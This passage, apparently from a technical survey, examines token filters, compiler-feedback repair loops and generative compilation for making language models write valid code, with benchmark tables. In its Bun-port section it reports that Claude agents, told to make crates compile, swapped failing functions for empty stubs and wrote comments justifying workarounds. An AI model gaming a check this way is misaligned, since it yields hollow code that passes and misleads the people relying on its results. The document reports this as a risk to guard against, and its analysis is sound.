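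A filter that forbids some valid programs does no harm if the model would never write them. For example, a Java 8 filter does no harm in a Java 25 project if the model learned only Java 8.

Biagiola and colleagues define alignment as the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Nobody can compute this for a real language, since T and C are infinite, so the formula is mainly useful as an illustration. A practical substitute is the share of the model's valid programs that the filter would accept.

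A complete filter, meaning one that allows every valid program, cannot lower the share of programs that pass their tests. Every correct program is valid, and masking never makes an allowed program less likely. If switching on a filter lowers the pass rate by more than chance would explain, the filter must have blocked correct programs, crashed or used up the available time.

### TypeScript with the filter on and off

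Biagiola and colleagues tested the TypeScript type filter of Mündler and colleagues with the same six models. Each model wrote solutions to the 159 HumanEval tasks with and without the filter, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, ten times in each setting. The weakest and strongest models also did 390 MBPP tasks. The experiment produced about 104,000 programs. Each run was limited to 300 seconds and 1,000 tokens, and an unfinished program counted as failing its tests.

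There were 24 combinations of model, task collection and temperature, and the unfiltered model passed more tests in all of them. The difference was statistically significant in 22. The two exceptions were Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama 34B on HumanEval at temperature 1.0. These are the HumanEval percentages at temperature 0.1, first without the filter and then with it:

| Model | Passed tests | Compiled | Hit a limit |
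|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 → 32.0 | 91.8 → 90.7 | 0.1 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 → 50.5 | 92.6 → 92.7 | 0.0 → 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 67.6 | 98.3 → 94.6 | 0.0 → 4.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 → 68.0 | 98.3 → 95.6 | 0.0 → 6.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 → 46.5 | 92.6 → 94.9 | 0.1 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 → 72.3 | 98.1 → 90.9 | 0.0 → 3.5 |

The filter is designed to guarantee that programs compile, but for four of the models, fewer programs compiled with it than without it. This happened because the guarantee covers only finished programs, and a filtered model often fails to finish. The filter did raise the compile rate of weak models at high temperature. At temperature 1.0, CodeLlama's rate rose from 85.5% to 92.0%, but the share of its programs that passed their tests fell slightly.

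For every model except Qwen2.5 32B, the loss in passed tests is smaller than the share of runs that hit a limit, or less than one percentage point larger, so unfinished programs could explain nearly all of it. Qwen lost ten points, although only 3.5% of its runs hit a limit. Part of the rest seems to come from filter crashes, since Biagiola and colleagues mention that about three points' worth of crashes disappeared when they later fine-tuned this model. Qwen's programs that compiled were also slightly less likely to pass their tests, at about 80% with the filter (72.3 out of 90.9) compared with 84% without it.

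Apart from the runs that hit a limit, 0.69% of filtered programs were invalid. A sound filter would have let none through, so the implementation probably has a few bugs. These bugs matter far less than the unfinished programs.

#### How unlikely the filtered programs are

To find out whether the filter pushed models towards programs they would rarely write, Biagiola and colleagues calculated the average negative log-likelihood of each program's tokens:

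NLL = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

P is the model's probability before filtering, so a lower P means a less natural program. For each task, the study compared ten filtered programs with ten unfiltered ones. At temperature 0.1, the filtered programs were significantly less likely on 22% of tasks on average, and significantly more likely on only 2%. The share with less likely programs ranged from 16% for CodeLlama on HumanEval to about a third for Gemma 2 2B on MBPP. At temperature 1.0, the average for this share fell to 16%, partly because unfiltered sampling also picks unlikely tokens more often there.

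The programs that ran out of time or tokens were by far the least likely. On tasks where both methods produced a correct solution, the likelihoods for the two methods were almost identical.

This pattern alone does not prove that gaps in the filter are the cause, because a complete filter also lowers a program's likelihood when it steers the model away from a real error. But a complete filter could not have lowered the pass rates, which fell in every setting.

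### A blocked function call

One blocked call can spoil a whole program, as in the earlier example of a forward reference, Gemma 2 2B's palindrome counter. The task is to count the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same in both directions) between 1 and n. The model starts to call `isPalindrome` on each number in a loop, but the filter stops it after the letters `is`. The model then completes the name as `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is "not a number". Later, it writes a new function for the missing logic, `isN`, but the program never calls it.

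The result compiles but is wrong. `isNaN(i)` is false for every number in the loop, so the function would always report zero palindromes if the rest of the loop stayed the same. For n = 3, it should report one even and two odd. A programmer facing this restriction would move the helper function to the top, but the model cannot change text it has already written. Biagiola and colleagues report that in other cases the switch to `isNaN` made the model repeat itself until it reached a limit.

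The filter in ChopChop, which covers a smaller part of TypeScript, led to similar workarounds. Nagy and colleagues found that models unable to write `new Array` often wrote `newArray(...)` instead. The syntax filter allowed this call to a nonexistent function, but the program then failed to compile. The effect of this filter varied greatly by model. Out of 360 runs each, the number of programs that compiled fell from 214 to 126 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, but only from 308 to 289 for CodeLlama 7B.

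A model can also get stuck after a correct rejection. In another example from Nagy and colleagues, CodeLlama 7B declared `divisors` as a constant and later tried to reduce it inside a loop. A type filter rightly blocks the second step, but it cannot go back and change the declaration. Stuck models usually generate blank space or comments, or in the worst case deeply nested arithmetic that slows the filter until time runs out. This wastes time, but the program would not have compiled anyway, whereas blocking `isPalindrome` turned a program that would have compiled into one that could not work.

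Biagiola and colleagues measured how common such cases are by running the filter's type checker on the 4,231 unfiltered HumanEval programs by Gemma 2 2B that had compiled. It rejected 982, or 23%. Without the filter, the model passed its tests 32.6% of the time, averaged over the three temperatures. If the checker rejected correct programs as often as other programs that compiled, the filter could have cut this pass rate to about 25%. The pass rate with the filter was 30.1%, so the model must often have found another correct solution. The filter also repaired some programs that would not have compiled.

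Rejections were concentrated in certain tasks. On 40 of the 159 HumanEval tasks, the checker accepted fewer than one in ten of the solutions Qwen2.5 32B wrote at temperature 0.1, so the filter forbids nearly all the programs the model would usually write for those tasks.

### The effect of a single space

No complete type filter exists for TypeScript, so the TypeScript experiment could not include one for comparison. Biagiola and colleagues therefore used TOML, a configuration file format with lines such as `port = 8080`. Its syntax is simple enough for a complete filter, and they could remove one feature at a time without limiting what a file can express.

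They adapted 100 tasks from a JSON benchmark, each with a description of the required data. Three models wrote each file ten times at temperature 0.1, with limits of 512 tokens and 60 seconds. The table gives the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference:

| Filter | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
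| Forbids comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Forbids dotted keys | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| Forbids all optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| Forbids only the space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

(Dotted keys, such as `a.b.c = 1`, are a short way to write nested tables. The comparison must ignore spacing, since otherwise a filter that forbids spaces could hardly match any reference.)

No model did worse with the complete filter than with no filter. Gemma gained most because 41% of its unfiltered files were invalid. It overtook the much larger Qwen2.5, which had less to gain from a syntax filter. Of Qwen2.5's 102 invalid files out of 1,000, 66 defined the same key twice, an error that TOML's grammar cannot rule out. The filter raised Qwen2.5's share of valid files from 89.8% to 93.4%, the same gain as repairing the other 36 would give. Excluding files that ran out of time, the 80B model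 made syntax errors in only 0.2% of cases, so the filter had almost nothing to correct.

Forbidding one optional space cut the 80B model's exact matches by 97%. Of its runs, 86.5% ran out of time and 10.6% ran out of tokens. Gemma ran out of tokens in 62.5% of its runs. Qwen2.5 finished every file and lost few exact matches, so results from one model may not apply to another.

Forbidding the space before `=` matters more than forbidding comments, because the model writes that space on almost every line and few tasks call for a comment. Tokenization may add to the problem. *Lost in Space* (2025) explains that some vocabularies contain two versions of the same token, one with a leading space and one without, and that the studies it reviews had not established whether a model learns to treat the two as equivalent. If a model nearly always writes ` =` as one token after a key, it may assign very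 little probability to a bare `=`. The filter would still allow more letters in the key, so the model could extend the name instead of writing `=`.

Forbidding every optional space did less damage to Gemma and the 80B model than forbidding only one. This may be because `port=8080` is a common style in other formats, while `port= 8080` is rare everywhere. But this is only a guess, since Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern.

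### Whether to allow too much or too little

When a filter cannot be both sound and complete, its designer has to choose which kind of error to accept. Biagiola and colleagues recommend putting soundness first, because only a sound filter guarantees valid programs. They would then reduce the bias by extending the filter or training the model to stay within it. Cesario, a member of the same team, agrees in *Language Models Need Some Space* (2026) that a system should exclude invalid programs entirely. He suggests using the training data, the language or the network's architecture to reduce the number of ways to write the same thing. For instance, if a language permitted only one style of spacing, there would be no harmless variants for a filter to block.

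The team's own results suggest prioritizing completeness over soundness. The filter that improved results was complete but let some invalid files through, while the sound but incomplete type filter made results worse. Checking each finished program, as ChopChop does, can catch the invalid ones, and a compiler can do this for any rule it enforces, but no later check can recover a valid program that the filter stopped halfway.

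The researchers who developed the type filter have since built a checker for Rust that is designed never to reject a program that could still become valid, though it accepts some that cannot (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026, *Generative Compilation*). It gives the model compiler messages instead of masking tokens, so a wrong rejection would also mislead the model about what to fix. The team therefore considers wrong rejections the more harmful kind of error in their setting.

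### Why the original study found gains

Mündler and colleagues reported that the type filter raised the number of solved tasks for all six models. Biagiola and colleagues found losses with the same filter and models. Both teams ran HumanEval at temperature 1.0, so their figures can be compared directly (percentage of programs that passed their tests):

| Model | No filter, Mündler | No filter, Biagiola | Filter, Mündler | Filter, Biagiola |
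|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 40.8 | 43.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 74.7 |

Without the filter, the two studies' results are within three points of each other, so the disagreement must come mainly from how they used the filter or scored its output.

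Both teams used the same time and token limits, so those do not explain the gap. The teams treated unfinished programs slightly differently. Mündler and colleagues evaluated whatever text existed when time ran out, while Biagiola and colleagues counted every unfinished program as a failure. This difference cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every unfinished program in the later study had passed its tests, three of the six models would still have done worse with the filter than without it.

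The main difference is which programs went through the filter. Mündler and colleagues used it only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, that was 17 of 636 programs, so about 97% of the programs in the filtered result had never passed through the filter. Biagiola and colleagues used the filter for every program, including the large majority that didn't need it, and this exposed the features it does not support.

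The first study estimates what a type filter could achieve if it covered the whole language, and its small gains are consistent with the rule that a complete filter cannot lower the pass rate. The second study measures the existing filter, so its result is the relevant one for anyone deciding whether to switch that filter on for all generation.

The first team's procedure is also a sensible way to use an incomplete filter. A developer can generate a program without the filter, compile it, and turn the filter on for a second attempt only if compilation fails. This cannot reduce the number of solved tasks, but a fair test would compare it with making a second unfiltered attempt, which may also compile.

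#### How far the findings apply

The TypeScript tasks are short standalone functions, and the TOML benchmark has only 100 tasks. Real projects rely on imports and their own classes, which the type filter does not support, so the losses there would probably be much larger. The study also covers only one type filter, a research prototype, so the losses are evidence about filters with gaps this large in language support, not type filters in general.

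Apart from Qwen3-Coder-Next, the models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer errors on such short exercises, so a filter has fewer errors to fix but just as many chances to do harm. They still make many errors on harder tasks. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash translate C libraries into Rust and use recently changed Rust libraries. Without compiler feedback, 46% to 68% of the results failed to compile, depending on the model and the task. Nobody has yet tested a type filter on such work.

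### Tests to run before using a filter

A developer can estimate most of the possible harm without generating any filtered programs, starting with a sample of the model's unfiltered programs for realistic requests. Programs written by people are a useful first check on a grammar, but they may use different features and spacing from the model's.

**Run the model's correct programs through the filter.** Each program should go in token by token, split exactly as the model wrote it, because a filter may handle the same text differently when the token boundaries change. Let a be the share of all sampled programs that pass their tests and that the filter accepts, and let r be the share that the filter rejects for any reason. Every accepted program keeps at least its original probability, whether it is right or wrong. The pass rate with the filter on must therefore satisfy

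a ≤ pass rate ≤ a + r,

provided that the filter does not crash or run out of time.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 programs pass their tests. The filter accepts 720 of these and rejects 80. It also accepts 150 of the 200 that fail and rejects 50. Then a, the share of programs that are both correct and accepted, is 72%, and r, the share rejected, is 13%. The filtered pass rate is therefore between 72% and 85%, compared with 80% without the filter. If the developer extends the filter to accept 70 of the 80 correct programs it rejected, the range becomes 79% to 85%, so the filter can lower the pass rate by at most one point.

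A small test sample can miss valid programs that the filter rejects. If the filter accepts all 300 correct programs in a sample, its true rejection rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Evaluations should also report results by task, since an overall average can hide a group of tasks on which the filter rejects nearly every correct program.

Sorting the rejections by the token where the filter stopped shows which missing feature causes the most rejections. The TOML results suggest that intuition is a poor guide to this. If a feature is hard to add, a prompt may help, for example one that asks the model to define helper functions before using them, although the models in the ChopChop tests often ignored such instructions at high temperatures. Fine-tuning, which a later section covers, is another option.

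Filters need to be tested on programs that they should reject. Renaming a variable in one place or deleting a bracket turns a valid program into a suitable test case, as long as a compiler confirms the error. JSON filters need this test as well. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six filtering systems on nearly 10,000 real descriptions of JSON data. It distinguishes declared coverage, the share of descriptions that a system accepts without an error, from empirical coverage, the share for which the system's output complies with the description. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. The systems from commercial providers had the lowest coverage on nearly every dataset but very high compliance rates, apparently because the providers support only features they can handle reliably.

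A filter can have a high compliance rate and still reject valid documents. One that allowed only a single fixed, valid document for each description would score 100%. Geng and colleagues reserve the term "true coverage" for a filter that permits every compliant document and no others, which they note is hard to measure because there are infinitely many possible documents. Testing the filter on the model's own correct programs at least covers those the model is likely to write.

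**Comparing full runs with the filter on and off shows its effect on the pass rate.** Both sets of runs should use the same requests, temperature and limits, and the filtered runs should apply the filter to every program, including those that would have compiled without it. Unfinished programs must count as failures. Recording limit hits, crashes, compile errors and failed tests separately helps because each points to a different repair. Any temperature above zero requires several runs per request. A drop in the pass rate beyond random variation means the filter is blocking correct programs, crashing or taking too long.

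Developers can find valid code that the filter wrongly forbids by keeping a record of the tokens it rejects despite the model's high confidence. When a model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the filter forbids it, either the model has made a mistake or the filter has a gap. A developer can tell which by finishing a few of these programs without the filter and compiling them. This check remains useful after release because a new model or an update to the language can create new gaps.

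## Letting a compiler reject or repair programs

A filter for a full language repeats much of the work of an existing compiler. Developers can instead let the model write a whole program unfiltered and then run the compiler on it. If the program fails to compile, they can discard it and ask for another, which is rejection sampling again, or send the error messages to the model and ask for a correction. Both methods work with commercial models that return only text.

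### The cost of discarding and trying again

Sampling programs until one compiles is a form of rejection sampling. If a fraction v of a model's programs compile and attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/v attempts on average, and the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − v)ᵏ.

| Share that compile | Average attempts | Chance that five attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 | 3 in a billion |
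| 90% | 1.11 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 3% |
| 20% | 5 | 33% |
| 1% | 100 | 95% |

Suppose a program takes g seconds to generate and c seconds to compile, and compiles successfully with probability v. Retrying until one compiles then takes (g + c)/v seconds on average, while a filter that slows generation by a fraction s takes g(1 + s) seconds. If compiling takes very little time, retrying is faster whenever v is above 1/(1 + s). The TypeScript type filter added 20% to 41% to the median time on HumanEval, so the break-even value of v is between 71% and 83%. Even for Gemma 2 2B, the weakest model in the original tests, 83% of programs compiled without the filter. For short functions like these, retrying should therefore take about as long as filtering or less.

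### Why retries can stall

The formula requires the value of v for the task at hand, which can be very different from the average over all tasks. For example, suppose a model has v = 99% on 90 of 100 tasks and v = 5% on the other 10, which involve an unfamiliar library. The average v is 89.6%, which gives 1.12 attempts per task, but the true average number of attempts is 0.9 × 1.01 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.9. After five attempts, nearly 8% of the tasks still have no valid program, while the formula with the average v gives about one in 80,000.

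A failure is also evidence that the task is hard. In this example, a task whose first program fails has a 91% chance of being one of the ten hard ones, so the second attempt succeeds only 13% of the time. All attempts on a task are affected by the same gaps in the model's knowledge. At temperature 0 they also produce the same text, so retrying doesn't help.

Real tasks show a similar split. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 180 tasks in ABAP, the language of SAP's business software. Each model tried every task ten times, with up to five corrections per run based on compiler errors and test results. On most tasks, the two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in either over 90% of runs or at most 10%.

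### What a passing compiler guarantees

Any program the compiler accepts follows every rule it checks, including the rules on imports, user-defined classes and Rust's ownership that the type filters leave out. The compiler also accepts every valid program, including one that calls a function defined further down. It can be this exact because it checks only finished programs, and it is updated when the language changes. Discarding failed programs preserves the relative probabilities of the valid ones, but repairing failed programs does not, because each correction depends on the program that failed.

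However, the budget may run out before a valid program arrives. Someone has to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and what the software should do if none succeeds.

### Sending the errors back

In a repair loop, the model receives its failed program together with the compiler's messages and writes a new version. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested the simplest form of this on 699 tasks in C. Sixteen models had up to five attempts each, and the loop stopped once the compiler gcc accepted a program. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) gave GPT-5 up to 20 rounds on exercises in Idris, a rare language with very strict types. *HELIOS* (2026) applies a repair loop to decompilation, which turns machine code back into readable source code. The table compares results with and without feedback, where "solved"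 means that the program passed its tests.

| Task | Model | Measure | Without feedback (%) | With feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Llama 3.3 70B | Compiled | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| C | Code Llama 7B | Compiled | 48.2 | 78.8 |
| C | Qwen 3 4B | Compiled | 18.0 | 97.4 |
| C | SmolLM 2 135M | Compiled | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Decompilation | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Compiled | 85.2 | 94.9 |
| Idris | GPT-5 | Solved | 39 | 96 |
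| ABAP | GPT-5 | Solved | 19.3 | 77.1 |
| ABAP | Llama 3.3 70B | Solved | 0 | 20.8 |

The huge gain for Qwen 3 4B calls for some caution. Its second attempts shared almost no text with its first, so the first outputs were probably not proper C programs at all. Kjellberg and colleagues also gave the models without a compiler only one attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than the compiler's messages. Extra attempts don't guarantee a large gain, though. Code Llama produced a valid program for 79% of tasks with feedback, whereas five independent attempts at its original rate would have done so for 96%.

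Compiler messages help most when they point to a specific fault. On the C tasks where the compiler made the biggest difference, syntax errors fell by 75% and undefined references by 87%, but programs in the wrong language, usually Python, fell by only 44%. A C compiler that receives Python reports a list of syntax errors, which makes the real mistake hard to identify.

For Idris, compiler messages seem to have helped GPT-5 more than documentation did. In Li and Krishnamachari's tests, GPT-5 solved 22 of the 56 exercises at first. It solved 27 with up to five rounds of reports from the exercise website, 34 with the language's reference manual, and 54 with local compiler errors and failed tests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the last method allowed 20 rounds, but with website reports, the rounds after the first had solved no more exercises. Most of the rounds dealt with compiler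 errors, and programs that compiled usually needed few further corrections. In the two exercises GPT-5 never solved, each fix caused new errors elsewhere.

Functional correctness improves less than the compile rate when the loop returns only compiler errors. Kjellberg and colleagues checked the programs for three of their tasks by hand, 48 generated with feedback and 48 without. With feedback, incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the gain was in programs that compiled but did only part of the task. In *HELIOS*, feedback raised the share of functionally correct programs from 49.2% to 53.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, less than half the gain in the share that compiled.

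#### When to stop repairing

Most of the benefit comes early. Llama 3.3 70B repaired 40 C programs on its second attempt and only two more on the remaining three. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe this decline with an exponential curve,

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt),

where E(t) is the effectiveness of correction number t and λ is the speed of the decline. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ corrections. For Qwen2.5-Coder λ was 0.46, so it halved every 1.5 corrections, and most of the 18 models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three. The models were mostly small or old, and the feedback came from tests on HumanEval, so the exact figures may not carry over to compiler errors. Part of the decline is also unavoidable, because the easy repairs succeed first and leave the hard ones behind.

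Adnan and Kuhn recommend abandoning the conversation at that point and starting again from the original request. Restarting helps if the model is stuck on a poor approach, since a repair usually changes only a few lines, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder 32B with up to four rounds of repair. The model solved 84% of tasks in at least one of five tries with a basic prompt, and 96% when the prompt included more context about the code. Most repairs again succeeded in the first round, so for the remaining failures, looking up the missing information would be better than sending the same kind of message again.

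### Compiling a program before it is finished

A repair loop wastes time when the model makes a mistake near the top of a long file and then writes hundreds of lines that depend on it. The Rust checker that Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues published in July 2026 avoids this by sending the messages while the model is still writing. They call the method generative compilation. Their tool, called a sealor, turns the unfinished program into a complete one that the ordinary Rust compiler can check. Here is a small example in Rust:

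```
fn count(names: &mut Vec<String>) -> usize {
    let first = &names[0];
    names.clear();
    let n = first.
```

The variable `first` refers to an item inside the list `names`, and the next line empties the list. Rust forbids any later use of `first`, because the item no longer exists. Up to the letters `first`, the last line could still become valid, since the model might be writing a longer name. The dot removes that possibility. The sealor then produces this program:

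```
fn count(names: &mut Vec<String>) -> usize {
    let first = &names[0];
    names.clear();
    &first;
    hole_val()
}
```

The system keeps the finished lines, reduces the unfinished one to a plain use of `first`, and closes the function. The placeholder `hole_val()` counts as a value of whatever type the function needs, so it doesn't cause a type error. The Rust compiler rejects the result because of `first`. The system maps the error message back to the original text, interrupts the model, and sends it the unfinished program with the error. The model starts again and can copy the item before emptying the list. A token filter could only have blocked the dot, without giving the model a reason or letting it change the second line.

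Some errors in an unfinished program, such as a call to a function that the model has not yet defined, may disappear as the model writes more code. The system ignores these until the file is complete, when the compiler checks everything. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved, for a small formal version of Rust, that their sealor never makes the system reject a program that could still become valid. They also proved that, at the end of each statement, it catches every program that can no longer become valid. For real Rust, they give only informal arguments. The sealor has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with about 600,000 in the part of the Rust compiler that it reuses.

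The method needs only the text that the model's provider streams to the customer. The compiler runs alongside the model and always checks the newest version of the text, so generation doesn't have to pause.

The experiments used the two kinds of Rust task mentioned earlier, translation from C and recently changed libraries, with seven models from Qwen 3.5 9B to Claude Opus 4.8. With ordinary feedback, a model could make up to 15 or 20 corrections, depending on the task. With generative compilation, up to ten of these were early restarts. These are averages over all models and both tasks:

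| Method | Did not compile (%) | Passed tests (%) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 65.9 | 26.4 | – |
| Feedback on finished files | 20.7 | 59.5 | 233 seconds |
| Generative compilation | 13.1 | 63.0 | 135 seconds |

Ordinary feedback accounts for most of the improvement. Generative compilation adds a smaller gain in correctness and saves a good deal of time, mainly for models that need many corrections. In three of the 14 combinations of model and task, though, fewer programs passed their tests with generative compilation than with ordinary feedback.

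The system saves time by catching errors early. In a replay of 961 faulty files, it typically reported an error three lines after the line where the compiler would eventually locate it, compared with 89 lines after for ordinary feedback. On average, it stopped a third of the way through the file. Its reports were also shorter, averaging 5.5 messages instead of 13.8, because an early mistake had less time to cause others.

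Models can still get stuck despite repeated feedback. At first, 66% of Kimi K2.7's translations failed to compile. With ordinary feedback, 39% still failed after 20 corrections, whereas fewer than one in 4,000 would have failed if each correction had been an independent attempt. Generative compilation lowered the failure rate to 11%. Weaker models often repeated the same faulty beginning after a restart, and Qwen 3.5 9B needed more than ten restarts on 41% of tasks. With either method, raising the limit from 15 to 20 corrections added at most 2.1 percentage points to the share of programs that compiled.

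### Compiler errors in the work of coding agents

Coding agents now routinely use compilers in this way. One of the largest documented cases is the port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised the port using Claude and describes the process in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He works for Anthropic, which develops Claude and owns Bun.

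The agents first translated all 1,448 Zig files without compiling anything, because compiling was too slow with so many agents at work. They then had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. A script ran `cargo check`, which looks for errors without building the program, on each crate (a Rust package that compiles as a unit), then saved the errors to a file, grouped by source file. Sixty-four copies of Claude worked through the list in groups of four. In each group, one copy fixed the errors, two looked for faults in the changes, and one applied the corrections. No agent ran the compiler during this work, so that they would not interfere with one another.

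When first told to get every crate to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs, which compiled but removed the feature. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The same risk exists in any loop whose only goal is successful compilation, and in training that uses compiler results as a reward.

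Even honest fixes could compile and still be wrong. In one, Rust freed a piece of memory that a library written in C was still using, and the library would then have freed it again. The compiler couldn't detect this because it doesn't check C code. A reviewing agent found the bug by reading the change.

Bun's existing tests, which include over a million checks, caught many of the remaining errors, and the port passed all the tests after 11 days. They missed 19 known regressions. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust removes the contents of `debug_assert!` from release builds, so release builds silently skipped a necessary step. The port used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

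### Where a token filter still has the advantage

Very small models gain little from error messages. SmolLM 2 135M wrote valid C for only 12.7% of tasks, even with five attempts. A filter doesn't require the model to use error messages, and a schema filter helped even a tiny model in the JSON tests.

A filter is a better choice for a rare language if valid programs are so unusual that retrying is hopeless, as with the SQLite test scripts. But not every rare language needs one, since GPT-5 did very well in Idris with a compiler's help. A grammar filter also catches only some errors. In ABAP, wrong or misplaced symbols made up 41% of GPT-5's errors at the syntax check, and faulty declarations, which a grammar usually can't catch, made up 43%. A grammar filter during generation can be combined with a compiler check afterwards. Wallraven and colleagues mention that SAP already uses a grammar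 filter for ABAP.

**Tight time limits** also favour a filter. A good syntax filter slows generation by a few percent, while one failed compilation can double the waiting time. That delay is acceptable for a coding agent that works for an hour, but often not for a program that has to answer in half a second. Software also can't easily take back text that it has already shown to a user or passed to another program.

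This method doesn't work without a compiler. Many in-house languages have only a loose description, or a tool that reports errors too late to fix them. InfoQ's *Your Next DSL Author Is a Language Model* proposes embedding such a language in a widely used typed language, whose compiler can then check the programs and supply the error messages. This suits a new language better than an old one with thousands of existing files, for which writing a grammar is probably less work.

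## Building the rules into the network's architecture and loss

Filters and compilers work around a network's mistakes, but designers can also change the network so that it makes fewer. They can add information about the rules to its input, add a penalty for breaking the rules to its loss, or add a component that adjusts its output. The first three designs in this section date from 2017 to 2021 and mostly use networks that are tiny by today's standards. They are still useful evidence because each team trained similar networks with and without the rules, which few teams can afford to do with a large model.

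### Telling the network which variables exist

*Neural Attribute Machines for Program Generation* (Amodio, Chaudhuri and Reps, 2017) describes a generator that writes simple C programs as syntax trees. It uses an attribute grammar, which is a context-free grammar whose symbols carry computed values, such as the set of variables declared so far. A declaration adds a name to the set, and the grammar passes the enlarged set to later parts of the tree. The paper uses only grammars in which these values flow from left to right, so that the generator can compute them as it builds the tree.

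They tested two rules separately: a program must declare each variable before using it, and a variable must have the type its position requires. A piece of ordinary software, which they call the logical machine, tracks the tree as it grows and helps the network in two ways.

The first is an extra input called the context vector, a row of zeros and ones. For the declaration rule, it has one entry for each possible variable name, and the entry is 1 if the program has declared that name. If there are five possible names and the program has declared the first two, the vector is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). For the type rule, it has one entry for each pair of a name and a type, plus entries that show which type the current position needs. The network has to learn from examples to choose names whose entry is 1, since nothing forces it to.

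The second is an addition to the loss:

Loss = L_xe + Σᵢ λᵢ · L_cᵢ

L_xe is cross-entropy, the standard loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the choice found in the training program. It treats all other choices alike. L_cᵢ is an extra penalty for breaking rule i, and λᵢ is its weight, which the team set to 0.1. A wrong choice that breaks the rule therefore raises the loss more than one that obeys it.

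Suppose a program in the training data uses `Var1`, and two networks each give that name a probability of 0.5. One network puts the other 0.5 on `Var0`, which the program has declared, and the other puts it on `Var4`, which it hasn't. Cross-entropy is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693 for both. If L_c were the total probability of undeclared names, the second network's loss would rise to 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.743, so training would penalize its mistake more heavily.

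Amodio and colleagues made 1,500 C programs for the experiment, averaging about 102 lines and seven variables. Their network was an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, with two layers of 200 units. They trained it with neither addition, with one and with both, and had each version generate 1,000 trees for each rule:

| Version | Trees that obey the declaration rule | Violations | Trees that obey the type rule | Violations |
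|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 187 | 9,426 | 116 | 7,707 |
| Extra loss only | 203 | 8,119 | 177 | 6,673 |
| Context vector only | 532 | 2,105 | 665 | 902 |
| Both | 582 | 1,846 | 674 | 697 |

Most of the improvement came from the context vector, which on its own accounts for 345 of the 395 additional trees that obey the declaration rule and 549 of the 558 that obey the type rule. The extra loss made violations 12% to 23% rarer but had little effect on how many whole trees obeyed the rules. Two of its gains, from 187 to 203 and from 665 to 674, could be due to chance.

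Even the best version broke the declaration rule in 42% of its trees. The violations were clustered, which matches the first section's prediction for real generators. The average was 1.8 violations per tree, so if they had fallen at random, only about 16% of trees would have had none. In fact 58% had none, and the other 418 trees averaged 4.4 each.

Allamanis and colleagues contrast this design with a filter, but the two differ less than that suggests, because the logical machine keeps running during generation. It recomputes the context vector after every choice, so the network never has to store what the program has declared. Only the version with the extra loss alone works without this software after training, and it barely improved on the plain network. In these experiments, a reliable list of facts about the program helped far more than the penalty for ignoring them.

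#### The missing experiment

Amodio and colleagues also tested a probabilistic grammar, a much simpler model than a neural network. It received the same context vector and never chose a variable whose entry was 0, so it never broke the declaration rule. But it predicted programs held back from training badly, with an average negative log-likelihood of 1.813 per token, compared with 0.253 for the plain network and 0.208 for the full version. If these are natural logarithms, the typical token had a probability of about 16% under the grammar, 78% under the plain network and 81% under the full version.

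The grammar did even worse on the type rule. It fitted its training programs almost as well as the plain network did (1.406 against 1.366), but on new programs its figure rose to 7.178, while the plain network's was 1.425. The type vector takes many more forms than the declaration vector, so new programs contain combinations that were rare or absent in training. A neural network can treat a new combination like similar ones from its training data.

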